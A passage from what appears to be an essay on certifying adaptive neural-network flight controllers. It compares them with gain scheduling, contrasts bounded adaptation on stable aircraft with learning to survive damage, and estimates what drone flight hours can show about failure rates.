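Many aircraft use gain scheduling, in which the controller selects different gains as speed and altitude change. Regulators already accept this practice, so supporters of bounded adaptation can also cite it as a precedent. Wilkinson and colleagues left such controllers out of their study because engineers can verify the few predetermined settings by ordinary methods. If engineers can also prove that every weight within certain limits is safe, and that the weights can safely change at any permitted rate within those limits, it matters less whether learning or airspeed selects the setting. The earlier proof for the undamaged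 plant, which covers every weight between -1 and 1, is such an argument. A regulator would have good reason to accept it if tests confirmed the plant model and the delay.

The argument becomes much weaker when the aircraft cannot stay stable without the network. The proof must then show that the network will learn safe weights before the aircraft passes the point of recovery, even though nobody knows the effects of the damage in advance. Limits on the weights are not enough to prove this. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no backup controller in this case, so approval might depend entirely on analysis done beforehand. On current evidence, regulators are right to treat the two uses differently. They could approve bounded adaptation that improves the handling of a stable aircraft using methods close to existing ones, but an airliner could not yet rely on learning to survive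 damage.

Military users have accepted adaptive control where nobody is on board, such as in a guided bomb mentioned by Wilkinson and colleagues. Small drones are a more useful source of evidence for civil aviation. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate for a small drone's software even if a fault could cause loss of control, because the consequences are less severe than on an airliner. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying two hours a day, would fly 73,000 hours in a year. If none lost control, the operator could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below one per 24,000 hours, but the target for an airliner is about 40,000 times stricter.
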